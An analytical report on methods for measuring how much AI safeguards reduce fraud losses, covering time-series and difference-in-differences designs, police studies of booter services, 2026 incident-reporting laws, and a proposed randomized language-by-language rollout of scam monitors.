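The simplest design is to compare losses before and after a safeguard, assuming nothing else changed. Suppose a developer starts monitoring accounts for romance scams on March 1, and an analyst compares fraud losses in February and March. At 2025's rate of growth, losses rise by about 1.9% a month. If the safeguard prevents 0.9% of March's losses, they will still be about 1% higher than February's, and the safeguard will appear to have done harm.

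An interrupted time series improves on this by fitting a trend to many observations before the event and projecting it forward to estimate what would have happened without it. The analyst has to assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time to change it.

Two searches of a large archive of research preprints found no study that had used this design, or any other, to estimate how far an AI safeguard reduced victims' losses. The searches didn't cover journals, news or companies' own reports, so such a study may exist. The nearest work on real fraud concerns the release of a model. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tested whether reports of online crime increased when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In words, their model is

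weekly reports = starting level + trend × weeks + jump at release + change in trend × weeks since release

They applied it to 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams on the website Chainabuse, from January 2021 to October 2023. The fitted trend had reached about 950 reports a week when ChatGPT came out. Weekly reports then jumped by about 722 and grew faster afterwards than before. In a second dataset, weekly reports of internet addresses involved in malicious activity jumped by 1.12 million, or about a quarter.

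ChatGPT alone is unlikely to explain a three-quarters rise in scam reports, because scammers would have had to adopt it almost immediately. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the same month ChatGPT was released, which may also have contributed by giving scammers new targets and the public new reasons to report scams. Luu and Samuel had no comparison group to separate the two effects, and they warn that their data may leave out other causes. FBI phishing complaints, by contrast, did not increase notably from 2022 to 2023.

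The result also weakened when they allowed for the price of Bitcoin and for the tendency of each week's count to resemble the previous week's. The jump remained statistically significant, but its 95% interval widened to between 58 and 1,342 reports a week. The faster growth afterwards was no longer significant.

Judging by these figures, the design would also be poor at detecting a safeguard's effect. To be statistically significant, a jump or drop had to exceed about 300 reports a week in the simpler model, nearly a third of the level at the time, and about 640 in the adjusted model. A safeguard that prevented 5% or 10% of cryptocurrency scams would not have been detectable in this dataset.

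### Comparing a protected group with an unprotected one

A difference-in-differences calculation uses a second group to show what would have happened anyway. It compares the change in a group that the safeguard affects with the change in one that it doesn't. Suppose a developer's new monitoring catches the long conversations typical of romance scams but does nothing about fake online shops. These are invented losses for the years before and after:

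| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scams | $100m | $110m | +10% |
| Fake online shops | $200m | $240m | +20% |

If romance scams had also grown by 20%, they would have cost $120 million. They cost $110 million, so the estimate of the loss prevented is

($100m × 240 ÷ 200) − $110m = $10 million

A before-and-after comparison would have shown a $10 million rise in romance scam losses. Including the second group in the comparison shows a $10 million saving instead.

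The calculation assumes that both kinds of fraud would have grown at the same rate without the safeguard, an assumption economists call parallel trends. If press warnings would have held growth in romance scams to 12% anyway, the safeguard prevented only $2 million of fraud. A change in reporting rates cancels out if it affects both kinds of fraud equally, but the warnings might also persuade more romance-scam victims to report what happened.

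Substitution can distort the estimate more, because it also changes the comparison group. Suppose that $5 million of the fake-shop losses came from romance scammers who switched after the new monitoring stopped them. Without that switch, fake-shop losses would have grown by 17.5%, to $235 million. At the same growth rate, romance scams would have cost $117.5 million without the safeguard. The safeguard therefore removed $7.5 million of romance-scam losses, but $5 million of that moved to fake shops. Victims as a whole saved $2.5 million, a quarter of the calculated saving.

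The two groups can be countries, but fraud figures in different countries often change in different ways for local reasons. In 2025, reported losses fell in Hong Kong and rose in the US. A researcher who had used Hong Kong as the control for the US would have found a large effect even though there was no safeguard.

A synthetic control deals with part of this problem by combining several comparison groups. If one country makes AI companies check their customers' identities, researchers can look for a weighted mix of other countries whose fraud losses followed the same path before the rule, perhaps 60% of country B and 40% of country C. If losses then rise by 30% in B and 10% in C, the mix rises by 22%. If they rise by 15% in the country with the rule, its losses are about 6% lower than expected from the mix. The researchers must assume that the mix would have kept matching without the rule,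 and that the rule didn't affect B or C.

Researchers can test whether a 6% gap could be chance by repeating the analysis for each country without the rule. If there are ten such countries and none has a gap as large, the country with the rule ranks first out of 11, which would happen by luck about 9% of the time. Meeting the usual 5% standard requires at least 19 comparison countries with reliable and similar fraud statistics, and there may not be that many. The design doesn't work for a safeguard that a developer introduces everywhere on the same day.

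### What police learned from attacks for hire

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) tested whether arrests, court cases and website closures reduced the number of attacks bought through "booter" websites, another kind of online crime. These sites let customers pay, often $10 to $20 a month, to knock a target off the internet by flooding it with traffic. Many customers are gamers who want to disconnect an opponent.

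They didn't need victims to report anything. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs decoy servers that look useful for relaying attacks, and these record each target when a booter tries to use them. The team modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the long-term trend, the time of year and Easter. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the model:

| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
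|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Closure of the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests and website seizures, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues first looked for drops in attacks and then matched them to events, so they could have credited the police with a random lull. About a dozen police actions and court cases fell within the study period. If drops came at random, each would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of starting within three weeks after one of these events. Coincidence could easily explain one or two of the five matches, but it is very unlikely to explain all five.

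The differences between countries are further evidence that the police had an effect. After the Webstresser closure, attacks fell in the US and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, a pattern that a global lull would not have produced. The team believes the increase was revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Police advertising gave the team its best comparison. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts warning that such attacks were illegal. People saw them only if they were in the UK and searched for booters. The team compared the slopes of the trend lines for attacks on UK and US targets, with each country's attacks scaled to the same starting point:

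| | During 2017 | During the adverts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

The difference in differences is −3.3 − 1.5 = −4.8. If the UK slope had steepened by as much as the American one, it would have reached 4.7, but growth stopped instead. The two countries weren't on identical paths beforehand, so the estimate depends on how we assume the UK slope would have changed. If it had steepened by the same percentage as the American one, it would have reached 4.1, and the effect would be −4.2. On either assumption, the adverts appear to have worked while they ran. Growth in UK attacks resumed after August 2018.

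A later operation was larger but had a shorter effect. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect.

Even the six-week figure may overstate the effect of the police seizures. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there had been no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the 2022 fall as an upper bound on the seizures' effect, because it may include a seasonal dip.

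They also found that about half of the seized booters soon returned under new addresses, but with 80–90% fewer visits than before. Attacks recovered anyway, perhaps because customers moved to new services. Someone who had counted only visits to the seized booters would have thought the operation a lasting success. An AI developer that counts only the misuse on its own models might overestimate its safeguards in the same way.

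Fraud researchers lack the advantages that made these studies possible. The decoy servers recorded attacks within days without relying on victims to report them, while much fraud enters the statistics only if someone reports it, often months later. Booter customers also tend to attack people in their own country, so an advert shown only in the UK should mainly protect UK targets, but scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar target people on other continents.

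The effects on attacks were also far larger than anything in the starting case for AI safeguards. The 2019 estimate for the FBI's December operation was not precise enough to distinguish a fall of less than about 7% from no effect. Even the large effects would have been hard to see in annual figures, because a fall of 20–40% that lasts six weeks reduces the year's total by only 2–5%.

### Events that might serve as experiments

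A natural experiment needs an event that changes offenders' access to AI for reasons unrelated to the level of fraud. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Fraud doesn't appear to have prompted the order, so its timing is useful. But everyone lost access, including honest customers, so the withdrawal can't show the effect of refusing a request or banning an account. At most, it could show how much fraud depended on those two models and couldn't continue with another.

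A lasting effect on losses would be hard to detect in 19 days. At 2025's rate, Americans would report about $1.1 billion in losses in that time. Suppose frauds using the two models made up 2% of this, and half of those losses could not have happened without them. Losses would fall by $11 million, which 44 additional frauds of $250,000 each would offset. Romance-baiting also takes weeks, so a gap in June might not affect payments until July or August, after the models had returned. Offenders could use older Claude models or a rival's in the meantime. Lawfare also reported that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and any overlap between the two restrictions would make their effects hard to separate.

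Anthropic could learn more from its own records than from loss figures. It could check whether accounts it later banned for fraud switched to its older models on June 12, went inactive, or went inactive and returned on July 1. That would be direct evidence of how readily scammers accept a weaker tool from the same company. However, the owner of an inactive account could have been using a rival's chatbot.

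A better design would rank types of fraud by how much they relied on the two models before June 12, then test whether losses fell most in the types that relied on them most. The OxyContin study similarly compared US states with different levels of earlier misuse of the drug. But no public source classifies frauds by the AI model behind them.

In January 2026, xAI limited the image-editing feature of its chatbot Grok after users had made sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Because Grok had posted many of these pictures publicly on the social network X, researchers could count them before and after this change to its safeguards without waiting for victims to complain. The count could show how far the limits reduced this use of Grok on X, which would be evidence about b for one tool.

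The count couldn't show how many people switched to another image editor. It might also exaggerate the effect of the limits, because xAI acted at the height of a public outcry. Misuse that has just surged often declines without intervention, and press coverage may have deterred some users and attracted others. The most closely related financial harm is sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025, but its published table gives the losses and breaks the reports down only by age, so it wouldn't show a fall in cases involving Grok's pictures.

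AI companies also release some models and features in one region before another. In principle, researchers could compare fraud in regions that got a model early with fraud in regions that got it later, and repeat the comparison each time another region got it. This would mostly measure the effect of having the model. A regional comparison would measure a safeguard's effect only if the developer introduced the safeguard region by region while the model stayed the same.

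Companies don't choose the order of release at random, and the regions that get a model later may have stricter laws or different banks. Offenders can also get around regional limits with resold accounts. The greater problem is that release dates apply where the scammer opens an account, while fraud statistics record where the victim lives. The fake dating agency that targeted Indonesian men probably operated from Cambodia, so a model's release date in Indonesia may have been irrelevant.

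Comparing languages could work better than comparing regions. Suppose a developer's filter detects scam messages in English from March but in Thai only from September. Between those dates, Thai speakers would be less protected than English speakers, wherever the scammers were. Researchers could test whether losses among English speakers fell relative to those among Thai speakers in March, and whether the gap closed after September. Some scammers would write in a language the filter didn't cover and translate the message with another tool, which would shrink the effect. Police would also need to record the language of each scam.

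### A jump with several possible causes

Even when a change is far too large to be chance, its cause can be unclear. In Japan, businesses outside finance and telecommunications reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between October 1 and 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They had reported 303 in September and 1,256 in the entire previous financial year. The daily rate in October was about five times September's. These are data breaches rather than frauds, though criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud.

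An interrupted time series would easily detect this jump but would not identify its cause. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports concern that the hackers used AI developed in China. It also reports experts' warnings that slow decisions inside Japanese organisations were letting the damage spread. If the hackers did use Chinese open-weight models, the safeguards on American chatbots could have been working perfectly throughout.

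Some of the rise may come from multiple reports of the same attack. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) points to attacks through contractors. A single attack on a contractor that holds data for 100 companies could lead to 100 reports, so a modest increase in attacks could produce a much larger increase in reports.

Public alarm could also have led to more reported incidents. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October 12, politicians in Japan's ruling party were speaking of a "state of emergency in cyber space". Companies that heard the warning may have checked their systems and found older breaches, or reported incidents they would otherwise have kept quiet.

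These explanations are compatible, and the monthly totals don't show how much each contributed to the increase. If an American developer had happened to relax a safeguard in late September, an interrupted time series analysis would have attributed the whole jump to that decision.

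## What should AI developers and regulators collect?

Many comparisons that could isolate a safeguard's effect fail because nobody has recorded a few simple facts, such as the date the safeguard changed or the language the scammer wrote in. Developers, police and banks could record these facts, but the laws on AI incidents don't require them to, because lawmakers wrote those laws mainly with disasters in mind.

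### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report "serious incidents". One, set out in *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), covers high-risk AI systems, a category for sensitive uses such as recruitment. The EU has postponed its main rules for many of these systems to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay includes the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. Even once those rules apply, a general chatbot that a scammer uses to write messages would rarely count as high-risk.

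The other duty matters more for fraud. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds deadlines and lists what reports should contain. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

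California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force. New York's similar *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. The OECD has developed common definitions and a reporting framework that governments can adopt, but it can't require anyone to report.

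| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death, or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models (deadlines from the code) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 15 for harm to property | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No duty to publish |
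| California | Mainly disasters with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; also some security breaches and losses of control | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
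| OECD | Direct or indirect harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | None | None | Voluntary |

Suppose a man loses $30,000 to a romance scammer who wrote every message with a chatbot. The case fits the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues quote, because AI use led indirectly to harm to property. But it falls far short of the threshold in California and New York, whose laws cover "theft by false pretense" only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and a single incident cost more than $1 billion. Losses in all the AI-tagged complaints that the FBI received in 2025 total $893 million, so they would have fallen short even if a single incident had caused them all. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 was large enough, but people directed it, so it probably wouldn't count either.

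California's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary could be accurate and include no fraud at all, but that would not show that safeguards had stopped AI-assisted fraud.

The EU's position is less clear. The code lists "serious harm to property" without giving an amount, and losing $30,000 is serious for most people. The only figure is a threshold of 5% of the purchase price, which suits a damaged machine better than stolen savings. It comes from the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields. Lawyers are unsure exactly which incidents must be reported, even when they happen at AI companies themselves. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving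 OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

In practice the amount may not matter, because the 15 days start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. The code tells developers to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and incident databases, but these sources rarely identify the model used in a fraud.

If a developer did report the $30,000 scam, its final report would be useful because the code requires an analysis of the causes, including any safeguard that failed or that the user bypassed. The code also requires any related patterns the developer has detected, which can include near misses. California's form requires only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

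None of these rules produces a record of how safeguards change over time. California requires developers to publish the release date and supported languages of each new frontier model, but a company can change its filters or monitoring without releasing a model. The EU code requires an up-to-date description of safety measures, which the AI Office can request, but the description needn't include earlier versions. The code also covers only measures against systemic risks, which may not include ordinary fraud. The rules apply to AI companies, so they don't require police, consumer agencies or banks to record whether a fraud involved AI.

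### A minimum dataset

Even complete incident reports cover only the cases where safeguards failed. To estimate what a safeguard prevents, researchers also need to know when it changed, how much use it covered, and how much overall fraud rose or fell.

| Who records it | Field | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Date of each safeguard change, by model, language and region | Without a date there is no before and after |
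| Developers | Flagged and refused requests, by type of fraud | Shows which frauds a safeguard touches |
| Developers | Total use | Turns counts into rates |
| Developers | Bans for fraud, grouped by operator where possible | Stops one gang with 1,000 accounts from counting as 1,000 offenders |
| Developers | Miss rate and rate of wrongly blocked requests, checked by outsiders | Separates more abuse from better detection, and shows the cost to honest users |
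| Police and agencies | How they established AI use: victim's guess, file analysis, seized device or developer's match | The FBI's tag gives all of these the same weight |
| Police and agencies | The tool, if known, and how confident they are | Needed for m, the share of AI-assisted losses involving safeguarded models |
| Police and agencies | Loss, date of first contact, date of each payment | A report in June may concern a scam that began in January |
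| Police and agencies | Language and type of scam | Lets researchers compare protected and unprotected groups |
| Banks and platforms | Attempts as well as completed frauds, including payments they stopped | A bank's new check could otherwise look like an AI safeguard's success |
| Survey organisation | Yearly victim survey with the same AI question each time | Catches frauds that nobody reported |

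The miss rate is the hardest of these to measure. A developer can't estimate it by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, because fraud is too rare. If one unflagged account in 10,000 belonged to a scammer, a reviewer who read the conversations from 1,000 of these accounts would probably find no scammers.

A better approach starts with scammers whom someone other than the developer has caught. Suppose police and messaging companies confirm 400 scam operators in a year, and a developer finds that 150 of them had used its chatbot. It had banned 45 of the 150 before anyone told it about them, so its monitoring caught 30%. If the developer banned 9,000 fraud operators that year, the true number on its service was roughly 30,000 (9,000 ÷ 0.30). The 150 matches also show that at least 37.5% of the confirmed operators used this company's models. That is evidence on m, which nobody has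 outside a few scam compounds.

Police catch some kinds of scammer more easily than others, which weakens this estimate. If the careless scammers they tend to catch are also easier for the developer to spot, the real miss rate is above 70%. Outside testers could open their own scam accounts and see how many stay open, though they may not behave much like real scammers. Similar results from the two methods would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

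In some cases, police may soon find it easier to establish that AI was used. The AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An investigator with a recording of a cloned voice could check it for a mark in seconds. A missing mark would prove little, because scammers can use tools whose makers ignore the rule. Phone calls also usually leave no recording to check.

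The survey needs about 1,000 victims each year for researchers to tell whether a rise from 12% to 15% in the share who noticed AI is more than sampling error. At the victimisation rate Gallup found, that means interviewing about 17,000 adults a year, more than three times Gallup's sample. The survey should also ask what made victims think of AI, to separate cloned voices from fake "AI trading bots". Researchers shouldn't change the wording later, even to improve it, unless they give half the sample the old version for a year.

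### Linking the records without exposing users

Linking a fraud loss to chatbot use requires combining what the police know with what the developer knows. If police gave the developer names and received those people's chats in return, investigators could read private conversations without a court order.

A safer method is for police and the developer to run phone numbers and email addresses through the same formula with a secret key, which turns each one into a meaningless string. They send the strings to a separate matching team that doesn't have the key. Without a secret key, anyone could work out which phone number produced a string by running every possible number through the formula. The team reports which case numbers match which account numbers. Researchers then receive a few facts about each match, such as the loss, the dates, the language and whether the developer had flagged the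 account, but never the chats.

To find scammers the developer had missed, the matching team would need codes for all the developer's accounts, including those of millions of innocent people. The team should delete every code that doesn't match. Private set intersection offers stronger protection, because it lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

Matching should use only the scammer's details, never the victim's. Many victims have their own chatbot accounts, and some will have asked a chatbot whether their new friend was real. Matching on the victim's phone number would expose those conversations and make it look as though AI played a part in the fraud.

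The matches will be incomplete because a scammer can use one SIM card for WhatsApp and another for ChatGPT, and the Latvian network's 49 million accounts show how cheap numbers are. A missing match therefore isn't evidence that the scammer didn't use AI. False matches are also possible, because phone companies reassign old numbers.

A national statistics office seems the best place to keep the linked records. The UK's office already handles confidential answers about crime, and it cannot fine an AI company. The AI Office and New York's new office will receive incident reports, but developers may share as little as they can with a body that enforces the law against them. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not admitting wrongdoing, though act legal asks whether that will hold in practice.

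Most of the raw data can stay with the developer. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should contain and what a developer should keep for investigators who ask for it. Chat logs are the second kind. The developer would keep them for a fixed period and release them only for a specific case, under the same legal process as now.

### A rollout from start to result

With these records, a developer could test a safeguard by introducing it in some languages before others, so researchers could compare how fraud changed in each.

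Suppose four large AI companies have each built a stronger monitor that reviews whole accounts for signs of romance-baiting. They act together because a scammer banned by only one company could move to another the same day. The monitors work in 12 languages. A statistics office randomly picks six languages to get the monitors on July 1, and the other six get them on January 1.

The office publishes its plan before July. Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining the question by who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Here the question might be how many adults who speak one of the 12 languages and are befriended online by a stranger lose money to romance-baiting in each six-month period. The plan also fixes the formula, the treatment of late reports and the publication date, so nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards. The office keeps the order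 of the languages secret, since scammers could otherwise plan around it, but publishes a digital fingerprint of the order so anyone can check later that it didn't change.

The office then waits. It counts each fraud by the date of first contact, and because the scams run for weeks and victims report late, it doesn't close the July-to-December count until the following June. These are invented results:

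| | January–June | July–December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six languages with the monitor from July | 6,000 | 6,300 | +5% |
| Six languages still waiting | 5,000 | 5,750 | +15% |

If the first group had also grown by 15%, it would have had 6,900 cases. It had 6,300, so the estimate is 600 frauds prevented, or 8.7% of the expected cases. At an average loss of $50,000, that is $30 million. A handful of huge losses could make the dollar estimate much less certain than the count.

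The count includes every romance-baiting case, so nobody had to establish whether any of these scammers used AI, and the recognition rate doesn't affect the count. It still includes the victims of scammers who switch to an open-weight model but keep writing in the same language. The 600 is what remains after that substitution, so the office doesn't need to estimate s, the share of blocked losses that happens anyway, for those scammers.

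The slower growth in the six languages that went first might be luck. The office can check because it chose those six by lot. There are 924 ways to choose six languages from 12, and the office repeats the calculation for each of them as if those six had gone first. If 20 of the 924 give a result at least as favourable as the real one, a result that favourable would occur by luck about 2% of the time.

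The second switch, when the waiting languages get the monitor in January, provides another test. If the monitor works, cases in those languages should then grow more slowly than in the first group. If cases rise by 6% in the first group and fall by 2% in the second, the estimated reduction is about 7.5% (1 − 0.98 ÷ 1.06). A local scandal or a bank's new policy could explain one of these gaps, but could explain both only by coincidence.

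Scammers who moved to an unprotected language would still inflate the estimate, as would scammers who switched between types of fraud. The linked records could show whether banned operators had reappeared in other languages.

The example also assumes an optimistically large effect. A reduction of 8.7% would need something like AI in 80% of the losses, safeguarded models in 60% of those, a monitor that raised b by 40 percentage points, and 55% of the blocked losses happening anyway. Whether the test could detect it depends on how much growth rates normally differ between languages. If they typically vary by about 4 points, the gap between two groups of six would have a standard error of 2.3 points, and the test would detect a 10-point gap. If they vary by 10 points, the standard error is 5.8 and the result would be inconclusive. The test couldn't detect a 2% reduction in either case. The office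 should use past data to work out what size of effect the test could detect before anyone agrees to it, because a test that can't detect a plausible effect will probably lead to headlines saying the safeguard failed.

### Is it fair to make some users wait?

If the monitor really prevents 8.7% of cases, starting it for everyone in July would have spared about 500 more people, who lost an average of $50,000 each. They didn't agree to take part in the test, and most will never know they were included.

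Whether this is acceptable depends on what the companies would have done otherwise. If their staff can check the monitor in only six languages by July, some users have to wait, and drawing lots is fairer than starting with the languages that bring in the most revenue. It may also be unclear whether the monitor helps, because it could close honest people's accounts or push gangs towards models that nobody monitors. But if the companies could launch in every language in July and already had good evidence that the monitor worked, holding it back for half a year would be hard to defend.

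The office can reduce the harm by shortening the gap to three months, though this would make the results less precise. It can also agree in advance to end the wait if early results are clear, but late reporting limits how early the wait could end. An outside ethics committee should approve the plan, since the companies and the researchers both have a stake in whether the test goes ahead.

### Secrecy, gaming and cost

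Detailed figures could help offenders. A scammer could use a public table of refusal rates by company to choose which chatbot to try first. Forum members already trade that sort of advice, but the table would make it more reliable. Researchers need exact dates and rates but can wait for them, so the office could publish combined figures a year late and keep the company-level data in a secure room.

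AI companies will object that total use, broken down by language and model, is commercially valuable. Existing laws mostly address this concern by withholding information. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions sent to legislators may have trade secrets removed. Withholding total use would ruin this dataset, because nobody could calculate a refusal rate without it. Giving researchers confidential access to the complete data would protect the companies almost as well.

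A more serious worry is that companies could game the measures. A company could improve its refusal rate by refusing more innocent requests or by counting one gang's 50 attempts as 50 successes. The rate of wrongly blocked requests would expose the first trick, and grouping accounts by operator would expose the second, provided that outsiders choose the sample. The rollout is harder to game because its result comes from police and bank records that the company doesn't control. A company could still refuse to take part unless it expected to do well, so regulators may have to require participation. They should also require publication whatever the outcome.

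Police would need to check only a random sample of complaints for AI involvement. They have the strongest grounds for objecting to the extra work, since forensic work is slow and the FBI received about a million complaints in 2025. But checking 2,000 complaints at five hours each would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff for a year. If AI were involved in 30% of them, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Police should sample large losses more heavily, because those account for most of the money lost. They will also need a "can't tell" category, which may be the most common answer.
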